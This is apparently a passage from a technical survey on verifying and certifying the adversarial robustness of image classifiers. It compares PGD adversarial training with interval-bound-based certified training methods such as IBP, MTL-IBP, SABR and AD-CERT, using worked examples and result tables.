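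Two PGD-trained networks were tested on all 10,000 MNIST test images at a radius of 0.1. The fourth column also includes adversarial examples that the solver found and PGD missed.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under PGD and solver | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 200 units | 95.98% | 90.97% | 90.26% | 90.26% |
| Convolutional, 4,804 units | 99.04% | 95.90% | 95.79% | 92.79% |

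The first network's robustness is known exactly, and PGD had overestimated it by 71 pictures in 10,000. The best earlier proof had certified only 84.59% of the pictures. For the second network, 3% of the pictures were still undecided when time ran out.

The PGD-trained network had 546 unstable units per picture, while a network of the same convolutional design with certified training had 121. The solver took an average of 136 seconds per picture for the PGD-trained network and 3.5 seconds for the other. The number of unstable units predicts the solving time much better than the total number of units does.

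Both PGD-trained networks were also trained with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, which probably made them easier to verify. Tjeng and colleagues tested the effect of zero weights on another MNIST network, which had certified training, by zeroing the smallest 80% of its first-layer weights and the smallest 25% of its second-layer weights. Certified accuracy rose from 69.19% to 81.74%, while the upper bound from adversarial examples fell slightly, from 85.64% to 84.97%. Much of the original network's low certified accuracy was therefore due to the difficulty of proving its robustness.

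### The relaxation barrier

Fast verifiers compute one bound for the whole ball and never split. Most of them replace each ReLU separately with a region that has straight edges, and the triangle is the smallest convex region that works for a single ReLU. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved that a large family of these methods, whether they work on the optimisation problem directly or on its dual, cannot give a better bound than the best relaxation applied to each layer separately, which for ReLU networks is the triangle.

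To test whether better methods could get nearly exact answers from the triangles, Salman and colleagues solved the triangle problem exactly for a range of MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, some with ordinary and some with robust training. This took more than 22 CPU-years. The optimum was only slightly better than an existing fast bound, and PGD's upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example was still 1.5 to 5 times the certified lower bound.

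In the tiny network above, the slack comes from treating each unit separately. At x = 0.1 and y = 0, both units receive 0.1 and output 0.1. The triangles allow each of them to output 0.15, for a total of 0.30, which is enough to make s positive. The two true outputs never add up to more than 0.2 anywhere in the ball, but a verifier can compute this bound only by considering the units together.

In a deep network, loose bounds in one layer widen the range of inputs computed for the next. More units then count as unstable, and their triangles grow. Certified training counteracts this, but PGD training does not optimize the computed bounds. On one PGD-trained MNIST network with 95.2% accuracy under attack at a radius of 0.1, a triangle-based verifier certified 0.4% of the images.

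The barrier applies only to methods that relax each nonlinear layer on its own. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes it by relaxing a unit together with the weighted sum that feeds it, and its fast verifier gives a tighter bound than the best possible triangle relaxation. Other methods relax several units jointly. Branch-and-bound still uses triangle relaxations but needs fewer of them, because each split makes one unit exact.

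### Proofs for networks not built for them

In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) set out to verify networks that had not been designed to be easy to verify. They described each ReLU exactly by requiring that its output is at least 0, is at least its input z, and satisfies output × (output − z) = 0. A semidefinite relaxation of these conditions tracks products between pairs of units, so it captures some information that the triangles leave out. Earlier solvers would have needed about 10 petabytes of memory for a network with 10,000 activations. The new solver's memory use grows only in proportion to the number of activations, although one proof could take three hours.

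On the MNIST network where the triangle relaxation had certified 0.4%, Dathathri and colleagues' method certified 87.8% of 500 test pictures, so at least nine tenths of the network's apparent robustness was real. On their largest PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, which had two million weights, they certified 32.8% at a radius of 2/255, while accuracy under PGD was 64.0%. They reported that the gap between the two figures kept growing in preliminary tests on larger networks.

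Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, went back to cheap linear bounds and made up for their looseness by splitting. Their starting point, CROWN, puts one straight line above each unstable ReLU and one below, then works backwards through the layers to get a single linear bound in terms of the pixels. This is fast on a graphics processor, but earlier versions could not make full use of what a split reveals. Suppose a branch assumes that a unit's input z is at least 0, and let ŝ be the linear upper bound on s. For any number β ≥ 0, adding βz can't lower the bound inside that branch, so

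$$\max_{\text{branch}}\hat s\;\le\;\max_{\text{ball}}\,(\hat s+\beta z).$$

The right-hand side is easy to compute, and it penalises points in the ball that violate the assumption. Every choice of β gives a valid bound, so the program can adjust β by gradient steps without invalidating the proof. It adjusts the slopes of the lower lines in the same way.

The table shows results for PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255. The small network has about 200,000 weights and the large one about two million. The semidefinite figures come from Dathathri and colleagues' tests, and the other figures come from 200 test images.

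| Network | Training radius | CROWN, no splits | Semidefinite | Beta-CROWN | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.2/255 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Small | 4.4/255 | 41.5% | 40.0% | 46.0% | 49.5% |
| Large | 2.2/255 | 21.5% | 32.8% | 46.5% | 65.0% |
| Large | 4.4/255 | 43.5% | 46.0% | 54.0% | 63.5% |

On the large network in the third row, better verifiers raised certified accuracy from 21.5% to 46.5% without changing the weights. Beta-CROWN averaged 32 seconds per image on that network, while the semidefinite method took more than 25 hours. On a PGD-trained MNIST network, at the larger radius of 0.3, Wang and colleagues certified 70.5% of the images, up from 1.0% for CROWN without splits. The network's accuracy under PGD attack was 76.5%.

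Training at twice the radius used for testing cut the large network's gap from 18.5 points to 9.5. Accuracy under PGD barely changed, so most of the gain came from the network being easier to verify. In Dathathri and colleagues' tests, the larger training radius also lowered clean accuracy from 80.3% to 72.0%.

The 54.0% in the last row is higher than the 50.02% that Gowal and colleagues certified in 2018 for a network with certified training. The 54.0% was measured on only 200 pictures, so its margin of error is about 7 points, and it came from a verifier three years newer. Still, PGD training followed by a good verifier was competitive with early certified training at this radius.

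However, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 usually targets a radius of 8/255. At that radius, the input to each first-layer unit can vary over a range up to four times as wide as at 2/255, and many more units become unstable. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that all branch-and-bound verifiers, including their own, were limited to fairly small networks.

### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Beta-CROWN became part of a larger program, α,β-CROWN, which won the 2021 edition of VNN-COMP, an international competition for neural network verifiers. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the program's new feature that year was Clip-and-Verify, which discards parts of a branch that it has already ruled out and tightens the bounds on intermediate units. This can greatly reduce the number of branches. *The 7th International Verification of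 Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a program still based on linear bounds and branch-and-bound. It also lists cutting planes, which are extra constraints that exclude impossible combinations of units.

*Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) adds another step, which looks for cases where fixing one unit also settles others. It tests this step with α,β-CROWN on four benchmarks of CIFAR and TinyImageNet networks with 14.4 to 31.6 million weights. The CIFAR benchmarks included adversarially trained networks. The step solved more cases on all four benchmarks and lowered the average time. The largest of these networks has less than a tenth as many weights as the record CIFAR-10 network, which has 366 million.

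In the same experiments, α,β-CROWN ran a PGD attack before attempting any proof, and the attack found an adversarial example in every case known to have one. Branch-and-bound then proved some of the remaining cases robust but found no further adversarial examples. This suggests that PGD misses few adversarial examples on such networks, though the unsolved cases could still contain some.

Despite this progress, Melis and colleagues (2026) still describe adversarially trained networks as hard to verify, and Kaulen and colleagues write that difficult properties often cannot be verified with a reasonable amount of computation.

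### What "≈0" means in CTBENCH

CTBENCH reports a certified accuracy of "≈0" for PGD-trained networks on every dataset and at every radius it covers. The networks are CNN7s, the seven-layer convolutional design researchers usually use to compare certified training methods. A footnote explains that Mao and colleagues ran MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier, on the first ten images for up to 1,000 seconds each, and it certified none of them.

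Ten pictures are a small sample. If they are typical of the test set, a certified accuracy as high as 26% would still produce ten failures out of ten about one time in twenty. Testing all 10,000 pictures at 1,000 seconds each could have taken 116 days on one machine, which is probably why only ten were tested.

The entry shows that the verifier ran out of time, not that the networks are fragile. If a network were fragile, an attack would have found adversarial examples quickly. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, the PGD-trained CNN7 kept 98.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, so most or all of the ten pictures probably had neither a proof of robustness nor a known adversarial example.

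Results at the same radius on smaller MNIST networks also suggest that CNN7 is more robust than MN-BaB can prove. Tjeng and colleagues certified 92.79% accuracy for their PGD-trained convolutional network, and Dathathri and colleagues certified 87.8% for a similar one. It would be surprising if a larger network with higher accuracy under attack had almost no real robustness. More likely, CNN7 has too many unstable units for MN-BaB to handle in 1,000 seconds.

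The "≈0" is still a valid lower bound, and an unproved network offers no guarantee to a user who needs one. But the bound does not show that a PGD-trained network is less robust than a certified one. For the PGD-trained CNN7 on MNIST, the true robust accuracy could be anywhere from about 0 to 98.97%.

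## Interval bound propagation and its mixtures with adversarial training

Certified training optimizes a network to be easy to verify by computing a bound on the worst case at every training step and adjusting the weights to improve it. PGD training has no such objective. Early certified methods trained on the bound, and their networks lost a lot of clean accuracy. Most later methods combine the bound with an attack, and the newest also train the network to match the outputs of an adversarially trained one.

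### The first provable training methods

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, started from the gradient. Let f be the score for a wrong class minus the score for the right one. Within an L-infinity ball of radius ε, f can rise by at most ε times the largest gradient anywhere in the ball:

$$f(x+\delta)\;\le\;f(x)+\epsilon\max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|\nabla f(x+\delta')\|_1,$$

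where the norm on the right adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Because the bound covers the whole ball, a network cannot lower it by masking the gradient at the original picture. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient depends on the picture only through which units are on. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore allowed every combination of on and off, including combinations that no picture produces, and bounded the result with a semidefinite relaxation. The gradient bound depends on the weights alone, so one calculation per pair of classes serves every picture.

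They also gave a reason to prefer training on an upper bound of the worst-case loss. An attack can underestimate that loss, and the optimiser may then drift towards weights where the training loss is misleadingly low. A loose upper bound makes the training loss too high instead, so the optimiser tends to move away from weights where the bound is loose.

On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, their network of 500 hidden units had 95.8% clean accuracy, 84% accuracy under PGD and 65% certified accuracy. They compared it with the larger convolutional network of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 89% at a radius of 0.3. To separate the effects of size and training, they also trained their own 500-unit design with PGD. It reached 89% under attack at 0.1, only 5 points more than the certified network, so they attributed most of the shortfall to their network's small size.

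In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) could train deeper networks. They replaced each unstable ReLU with the triangle that verifiers use, which turns the search for the worst case into a linear program. Solving that program for every picture and wrong class would be far too slow, but any feasible solution of its dual gives a valid bound, and one backward pass through a slightly modified network produces one.

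Wong and Kolter's convolutional MNIST network had 98.20% clean accuracy and 94.18% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.1, less than 1.5 points below the exact value that Tjeng and colleagues later found. Wong and Kolter presented their method as the next step after the min-max training of Mądry and colleagues, but they used PGD only as an attack, not to train a network for comparison.

Training took five hours, 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* reduced the computation by estimating the bound from random projections. With ten projections, a pass through the MNIST training set took less than a minute, and accuracy was comparable to that from training on the exact bound.

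Training a network on one of these bounds fitted it to that bound, and the other bound could then certify few images. Raghunathan and colleagues tested two networks of the same design at a radius of 0.1. For the network trained on the semidefinite bound, that bound certified 65% of images and the linear-programming bound certified 1%. For the network trained on the linear-programming bound, that bound certified 74% and the semidefinite bound certified 7%. Both networks resisted PGD on more than three quarters of the images.

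### Interval bounds

Wong and Kolter had dismissed a much simpler bound as "essentially vacuous". This bound computes a range for each unit, then assumes that every unit in a layer can take any value in its range independently of the others. For a small network with random weights, the true range of one output was 1.81 to 1.85, but the simple bound gave −11.68 to 13.47. A year later, Gowal and colleagues showed that training a network on this bound, called interval bound propagation (IBP), could make the bound tight.

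IBP describes the possible inputs to a layer by a midpoint μ and a half-width r for each value. At the first layer, μ is the picture and r is the radius ε. A layer with weights W and biases b gives

$$\mu_{\text{new}}=W\mu+b,\qquad r_{\text{new}}=|W|\,r,$$

where |W| is the matrix of absolute weights. The new range runs from μ_new − r_new to μ_new + r_new. Since a ReLU never decreases as its input rises, IBP simply applies it to both ends of the range.

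Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

$$y=1.5-\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x).$$

Let y be the right class's score minus the wrong class's score, so the input is safe if y stays positive. The two ReLU terms always add up to |x|, so the lowest possible y is 0.5 and the input is safe.

1. The inputs to the two ReLUs are x and −x. Both have midpoint 0 and half-width 1, so both range from −1 to 1.
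2. After the ReLUs, both values range from 0 to 1, with midpoint 0.5 and half-width 0.5.
3. The midpoint of y is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, and its half-width is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

The range for y is therefore −0.5 to 1.5, and IBP cannot certify the input. y could reach −0.5 only if both ReLUs output 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at once.

### How training tightens the bound

Suppose training can change the weights on the two ReLUs, so that

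$$y=1.5-v_1\max(0,x)-v_2\max(0,-x),$$

with neither weight negative. The true minimum is 1.5 minus the larger weight, but the IBP bound is 1.5 minus their sum. An attack at x = 1 gives training a reason to lower v₁ only. The IBP bound rises whenever either weight falls, and if v₂ drops to 0 while v₁ stays at 1, the bound becomes 0.5, which is exact.

This change can lower clean accuracy. The original network gave y = −0.5 at both x = 2 and x = −2, so it put inputs far from 0 on either side into the other class. With v₂ = 0, it still puts x = 2 in that class, but it now gives y = 1.5 at x = −2. If the far inputs on both sides belong to the other class, making the bound tight has introduced an error at x = −2.

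The formula for r creates the same pressure in larger networks. The half-width adds up the absolute values of the weights, so positive and negative weights can't cancel there as they can in the midpoint. To keep the final range narrow, training has to shrink weights or switch units off, and both limit the functions the network can represent.

Gowal and colleagues found that training on the bound from the start was unstable, so they began with a radius of 0 and raised it slowly, while shifting from the ordinary loss alone to an equal mix of it and the IBP loss. They also merged the last layer with the subtraction of one class score from another, because bounding the two scores separately would allow them to take values that never occur together.

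After training, the networks had much tighter interval bounds. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP certified 31.56% of images and a slow solver certified 32.04%. On MNIST at 0.3, the figures were 91.79% and 91.95%. The bounds were still loose in some cases, including the CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, where the solver certified about 6 percentage points more than IBP.

IBP training was also fast. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with seven-step PGD training and two minutes with Wong and Kolter's method using random projections.

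### The 2018 comparison with PGD training

Gowal and colleagues compared IBP with PGD training on the same set of architectures. The attacks in the first four rows used 200 PGD steps with ten restarts. The last row is for ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

| Dataset and radius | PGD-trained: clean | PGD-trained: under PGD | IBP: clean | IBP: under PGD | IBP: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
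| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.41% | 98.66% | 98.94% | 97.89% | 97.77% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.30% | 96.27% | 98.34% | 93.88% | 91.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 84.46% | 57.99% | 70.16% | 54.91% | 50.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 79.67% | 24.05% | 49.49% | 34.77% | 32.04% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | 48.48% | 29.97% | 15.96% | 9.12% | 6.13% |

PGD training gives higher clean accuracy in every row, and higher accuracy under attack in every row except CIFAR-10 at 8/255. There, the IBP network's certified accuracy is higher than the PGD-trained network's accuracy under attack, so the IBP network is more robust on these test images.

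However, that result is about a weak PGD-trained network. Gowal and colleagues say in a footnote that it holds only for the network sizes they tried. The best PGD-trained network known at the time had 47.04% accuracy under a 20-step attack, while their large IBP network had 39.9% under an attack of the same length. Their PGD-trained network had 79.67% clean accuracy but only 24.05% under attack, so it may also have suffered from robust overfitting.

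The loss of clean accuracy is much clearer. An ordinary network in the same tests had 83.34% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. PGD training at 8/255 lowered this by less than 4 points, and IBP training by almost 34.

### Why looser bounds train better

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) introduced CROWN-IBP, which uses a tighter bound to stabilise early training, when IBP's bounds are loosest. It runs IBP forwards to get ranges for the units in the middle of the network, then uses CROWN's linear bounds backwards from the output. This takes less computation than running CROWN for every layer. The training loss combines the resulting bound with the plain IBP bound, and the usual schedule shifts weight from the CROWN-IBP bound to the IBP bound as training proceeds. CROWN-IBP consistently gave higher clean and certified accuracy than the other IBP methods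 in the paper.

But using a tighter bound throughout training generally gives worse networks than IBP does. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) traces this to two properties of the training loss.

One problem with CROWN's bounds is that they can jump when the network's weights change slightly. CROWN chooses the slope of the line below each unstable ReLU according to the range of the unit's input. If the range extends further below 0 than above it, the line is flat at 0, and otherwise it has a slope of 1. For a range of −1 to 0.99, the lower line is 0 everywhere. If a small weight update raises the upper end to 1.01, the slope switches to 1 and the line's lowest value drops from 0 to −1. IBP's lower bound on the unit's output is 0 in both cases. Gradient descent works poorly on a loss with such jumps because the gradient doesn't reflect them. On a five-layer MNIST network, CROWN's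 bounds had more discontinuities than those of the other relaxations tested.

The other property is sensitivity, or how sharply the bound changes when the weights change slightly. DeepZ, a relaxation that tracks how units depend on shared inputs, is tight and has no jumps, but its bound became highly sensitive very early in training, which would explain its poor results.

Both explanations concern the difficulty of optimising the loss, so better networks that a tighter bound could certify may still exist. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, cites work suggesting that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more, and attempts to overcome the optimisation problems. Verification avoids these problems because the weights are fixed, so researchers commonly train with loose interval bounds and certify with tight ones.

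### Attacks inside certified training

Researchers began using adversarial attacks in IBP training almost immediately. According to a footnote in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, which cites direct communication with Gowal and colleagues, their CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 needed an extra PGD loss. Without it, certified accuracy fell from 32.04% to 27.09%.

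Later methods made the mixture deliberate. Melis and colleagues describe three of the main ones.

**SABR** (2023) applies IBP to a small box instead of the whole ball. It runs an attack, then places a box with a fraction of the full radius around the adversarial point, shifting the centre if necessary to keep the box inside the ball. In the original example with x between −1 and 1, if the attack ends at x = 1 and the box has a half-width of 0.2, the box runs from 0.6 to 1. The second ReLU is off throughout this box, and IBP's lower bound on y is 0.5, which is exact. With a half-width of 0.6, the box runs from −0.2 to 1 and the bound falls to 0.3. With the full half-width of 1, the bound is −0.5 again. Small boxes leave fewer units unstable, so interval errors tend to build up less.

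**TAPS** (2023) divides the network into two parts instead of dividing the ball. IBP computes a range for each value at the split, and an attack then searches those ranges for the values that give the worst output from the second part. The ranges can overestimate the worst case because they include combinations that no picture produces, while the attack can underestimate it by missing the worst combination. In the example, if the split came after the ReLUs, the attack could choose an output of 1 for both and find −0.5, the same as IBP. TAPS can help when the second part has several layers, where interval bounds would loosen further. It also takes a lot of computation, since it runs a separate attack for each class. STAPS combines TAPS with SABR's small box.

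**MTL-IBP** (2024) leaves both calculations alone and adds up their losses:

$$L_{\text{MTL-IBP}}=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{PGD}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

CC-IBP, from the same work, mixes the score differences instead of the losses and computes one loss from the result. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−y)), where y is the score difference. If y is 0.5 under the attack and −0.5 under IBP, the losses are 0.47 and 0.97. With α at 0.5, MTL-IBP averages these losses to 0.72, while CC-IBP averages the score differences to 0 and gets a loss of 0.69. For cross-entropy, MTL-IBP's loss is never lower than CC-IBP's at the same α.

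The best weight α on the IBP term can be very small. In one MTL-IBP-style method from 2026, it was 0.01 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. Even at a weight of 0.01, the IBP term can have much more than 1% of the influence, because the interval loss and its gradient may be many times larger than those of the attack.

### Expressive losses

SABR, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP all have a setting that moves the loss from pure adversarial training to pure IBP training. The 2024 work that introduced the last two named this property expressivity. As De Palma defines it, a loss with a parameter α between 0 and 1 is expressive if:

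- it equals the attack loss at α = 0 and the interval loss at α = 1;
- it lies between those two losses for every other α;
- it changes continuously with α and never falls as α rises.

The true worst-case loss also lies between the attack loss and the interval loss, but an expressive loss may be above or below it. If the example is changed to y = 1.5 − max(0, x) − 2 max(0, −x), then y is −0.5 at x = −1, so the input is unsafe. An attack that starts at a positive x moves to x = 1 and reaches y = 0.5. SABR's box from 0.6 to 1 also gives 0.5. With α at 0.01, MTL-IBP's loss is 0.49, about half the true worst-case loss of 0.97, so a low training loss would not prove that the input is safe.

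Certificates for the trained network are still valid because they don't depend on the training loss. After training, a verifier checks the entire ball, usually with branch-and-bound. In this example it would find y = −0.5 and would not certify the input. A poor training loss can produce a network that can be certified on few inputs.

An expressive loss thus gives up a guarantee that the user doesn't need during training. This lets the network keep some of the cancelling weights and unstable units that pure IBP training would remove. As α falls, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack generally rise. Certified accuracy also rises at first, because the network classifies more images correctly, then drops steeply once the network becomes too hard to verify.

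### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Knowledge distillation trains a network, the student, to imitate the outputs of another network, the teacher. Melis and colleagues use it in AD-CERT to replace the attack half of MTL-IBP. Their teacher is an adversarially trained network whose weights stay fixed. If t(x) stands for the probabilities that the teacher assigns to the classes and f for those of the student, the loss is

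$$L_{\text{AD-CERT}}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(t(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)+\alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}},$$

where δ is the result of a PGD attack on the student. The first term asks the student to give the same answer on the attacked picture as the teacher gives on the original. TRADES has a similar term, but compares the network with its own output on the original picture. The second term is the usual interval loss with the true label, and the teacher has no part in it.

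Melis and colleagues show that the first term has the same effect on the student's weights as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the label. For each class, the gradient with respect to the student's score is the student's probability minus the teacher's, so the student's target is to match the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives 0.8 to "horse" and 0.2 to "dog", the ideal gap between the student's two scores is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the loss smoother. It may also help the interval bounds, since wide score gaps tend to need large weights.

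The distillation term is not a true lower bound on the worst-case loss, so AD-CERT does not meet the formal definition of an expressive loss. It still works in much the same way, with α controlling the balance.

Teacher and student are both CNN7s, and α,β-CROWN attempted the proofs with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
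| MNIST, 0.1 | Teacher | 99.47% | 98.97% | ≈0 |
| | Student | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Teacher | 99.43% | 93.83% | ≈0 |
| | Student | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | ≈0 |
| | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | ≈0 |
| | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.78% | 33.16% | ≈0 |
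| | Student | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the student's clean accuracy is almost 20 points lower than the teacher's, and its accuracy under attack is 5.3 points lower. But the student's true robust accuracy is known to lie between 35.84% and 36.69%, while the teacher's could be anywhere up to 41.99%, so we can't tell from these figures which network is more robust.

On MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.3, the student is more robust than the teacher. Its certified accuracy is 93.98%, while the teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack is 93.83%. The difference is only 15 images in 10,000, but no stronger attack or better verifier could reverse it.

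Each "≈0" is based on only ten images, as in CTBENCH. De Palma ran a larger test on similar teachers, with 500 images and 600 seconds per image. The verifier certified 1.2% of images on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, none on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 17.4% on TinyImageNet, so the "≈0" for TinyImageNet could be far too low.

Certifying the students is also slow. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, training took about seven hours on part of a graphics processor, and certification took three days. At 8/255, where α is fifty times larger and the interval term shapes the network more strongly, certification took ten hours.

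### What the teacher contributes

Training a student network to match a robust teacher on unaltered images does not make the student robust. Melis and colleagues removed the interval term and trained students on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 to match an adversarially trained teacher. A student trained on unaltered images had 0.52% accuracy under AutoAttack, while one trained on attacked images had 41.64%, close to the teacher's 42.48%.

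The full AD-CERT method keeps about half of its gain over CC-IBP when its teacher has only ordinary training, perhaps because any teacher supplies probabilities instead of hard labels. At 8/255, AD-CERT certified 35.85% in this set of tests with a robust teacher and 35.37% with an ordinary one, while CC-IBP, which has no teacher, reached 34.80%. These differences are small, though. Over three training runs, AD-CERT's certified accuracy varied by about 0.15 points around an average of 35.78%, while MTL-IBP's varied by 0.90 around 35.05%.

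### AD-CERT and CC-DIST

De Palma had used an adversarially trained teacher in a different way a few months earlier. His method, CC-DIST, makes the student imitate the teacher's features, the values that enter the last layer, and adds this to the CC-IBP loss:

$$L_{\text{CC-DIST}}=L_{\text{CC-IBP}}+\beta\sum_i\max\big\{(\underline h_i-t_i)^2,\;(\overline h_i-t_i)^2\big\}.$$

tᵢ is the teacher's feature on the original picture. The two values of h are the ends of a range for the student's feature. This range blends the feature's value on the attacked picture with its interval bounds, using the same α as CC-IBP. If the feature is 0.4 under attack, its interval bounds are 0 and 1, and α is 0.5, the blended range is 0.2 to 0.7. If the teacher's feature is 0.5, the penalty is the squared distance to the further end of that range, 0.3² = 0.09. The imitation term therefore includes the interval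 bounds, whereas AD-CERT keeps them separate.

Averaged over six training runs, CC-DIST raised CC-IBP's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255 from 63.51% to 64.43%, and its clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59%. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by a percentage point and certified accuracy barely changed. On downscaled ImageNet images, CC-DIST reached 14.12% certified accuracy, more than twice what Gowal and colleagues achieved in 2018 at the same radius.

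Melis and colleagues used the same teacher, settings and verifier for both methods. The table lists the resulting certified accuracies beside the averages that De Palma obtained with his own teacher and settings.

| Dataset and radius | AD-CERT, Melis and colleagues | CC-DIST, Melis and colleagues | CC-DIST, De Palma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 65.20% | 59.80% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.60% | 34.55% | 35.05% |
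| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 27.68% | 23.57% | 27.61% |

AD-CERT leads by as much as 5.4 points in the shared set-up, but most of that lead disappears when it is compared with De Palma's own figures for CC-DIST. With one exception on TinyImageNet, the shared settings were the ones chosen for AD-CERT. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning of CC-DIST and its teacher could narrow the gap. The comparison therefore shows that CC-DIST is more sensitive to its set-up, but it is only weak evidence that AD-CERT is better when both are well tuned.

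AD-CERT has more certificates than CC-DIST at 2/255 because its networks are easier to verify, not because they resist attacks better. In the shared set-up, CC-DIST had 69.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and AD-CERT 68.38%, and CC-DIST's clean accuracy was almost 2 points higher. The verifier left about 10% of the test images undecided for CC-DIST and about 3% for AD-CERT.

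## PGD-trained and certified networks on the same architecture

The most robust adversarially trained networks are large WideResNets, while researchers in certified training mostly use the much smaller CNN7. Differences between the published results therefore reflect both the training method and the network. Mao and colleagues removed much of this confounding in CTBench by training CNN7 with two adversarial methods and six certified ones at the same radii.

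### One network, eight training methods

Mao and colleagues built the benchmark mainly to compare certified methods with each other. Researchers had often copied results for competing methods from earlier papers, although those papers used different verifiers and time limits and typically reported the best of three training runs.

In CTBench, every network is a CNN7 with over 10 million weights. In each setting, all eight methods train for the same number of passes through the data: 70 on MNIST, 240 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 160 in the other two settings. The radius rises gradually from 0 early in training. Mao and colleagues tuned each method's hyperparameters, such as the strength of a penalty on large weights. The verifier MN-BaB attempts the proofs that bounds needing less computation cannot complete, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture.

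They also corrected a fault in earlier code. CNN7 uses batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values by their average and spread over a group of images. Some earlier programs used one set of averages for the clean loss and another for the loss under attack, so the two losses came from slightly different networks.

Tuning probably mattered more than this correction. For IBP on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the best published certified accuracy was 93.10%. With the new code, IBP reached 93.18% with the old settings and 93.80% with tuned ones. The best newer method's lead over IBP shrank from 0.52 to 0.15 percentage points.

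The two adversarial baselines are ordinary PGD training and EDAC, which adds an extra gradient step so that the network trains on adversarial examples it is less certain about. This is meant to make robustness carry over better from training images to new ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, EDAC took about twice as long to train as PGD.

### Two different attacks

Mao and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the adversarially trained networks. On the certified networks, they combined PGD with the search for adversarial examples that MN-BaB runs during a proof attempt. They describe the two tests as similar in strength, with the combined test slightly stronger on certified networks because a complete search can find examples that gradient steps miss. The search would probably add little on PGD-trained networks, where MN-BaB usually runs out of time.

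The difference in attacks matters little for the certified networks. Unlike the adversarially trained networks, they have a certified accuracy, which is a lower bound on their accuracy under any attack within the same radius. For example, MTL-IBP has 36.02% accuracy under attack and 35.41% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so no attack within that radius could lower the first figure by more than 0.61 points.

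Attacks on certified networks are also more reliable. Mao and colleagues gave each network 50 randomly changed versions of a picture and counted the units that switched on or off. On MNIST at 0.1, the IBP-trained network had about a third as many of these unstable units as the EDAC-trained one. Having fewer unstable units means the loss has fewer kinks that can misdirect a gradient-based attack.

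### Results on CNN7

The table gives the main results. The "≈0" entries again reflect the verifier's time limit.

| Dataset and radius | Method | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD | 99.43% | 93.83% | ≈0 |
| | EDAC | 99.51% | 95.02% | ≈0 |
| | IBP | 98.54% | 94.30% | 93.80% |
| | TAPS | 98.56% | 94.66% | 93.95% |
| | MTL-IBP | 98.74% | 94.55% | 93.90% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | ≈0 |
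| | EDAC | 89.18% | 72.42% | ≈0 |
| | IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 78.71% | 35.93% | ≈0 |
| | EDAC | 78.95% | 42.48% | ≈0 |
| | IBP | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| | SABR | 52.71% | 36.11% | 35.34% |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | PGD | 46.78% | 33.16% | ≈0 |
| | EDAC | 46.79% | 33.16% | ≈0 |
| | IBP | 26.77% | 19.84% | 19.82% |
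| | MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 28.49% | 27.73% |

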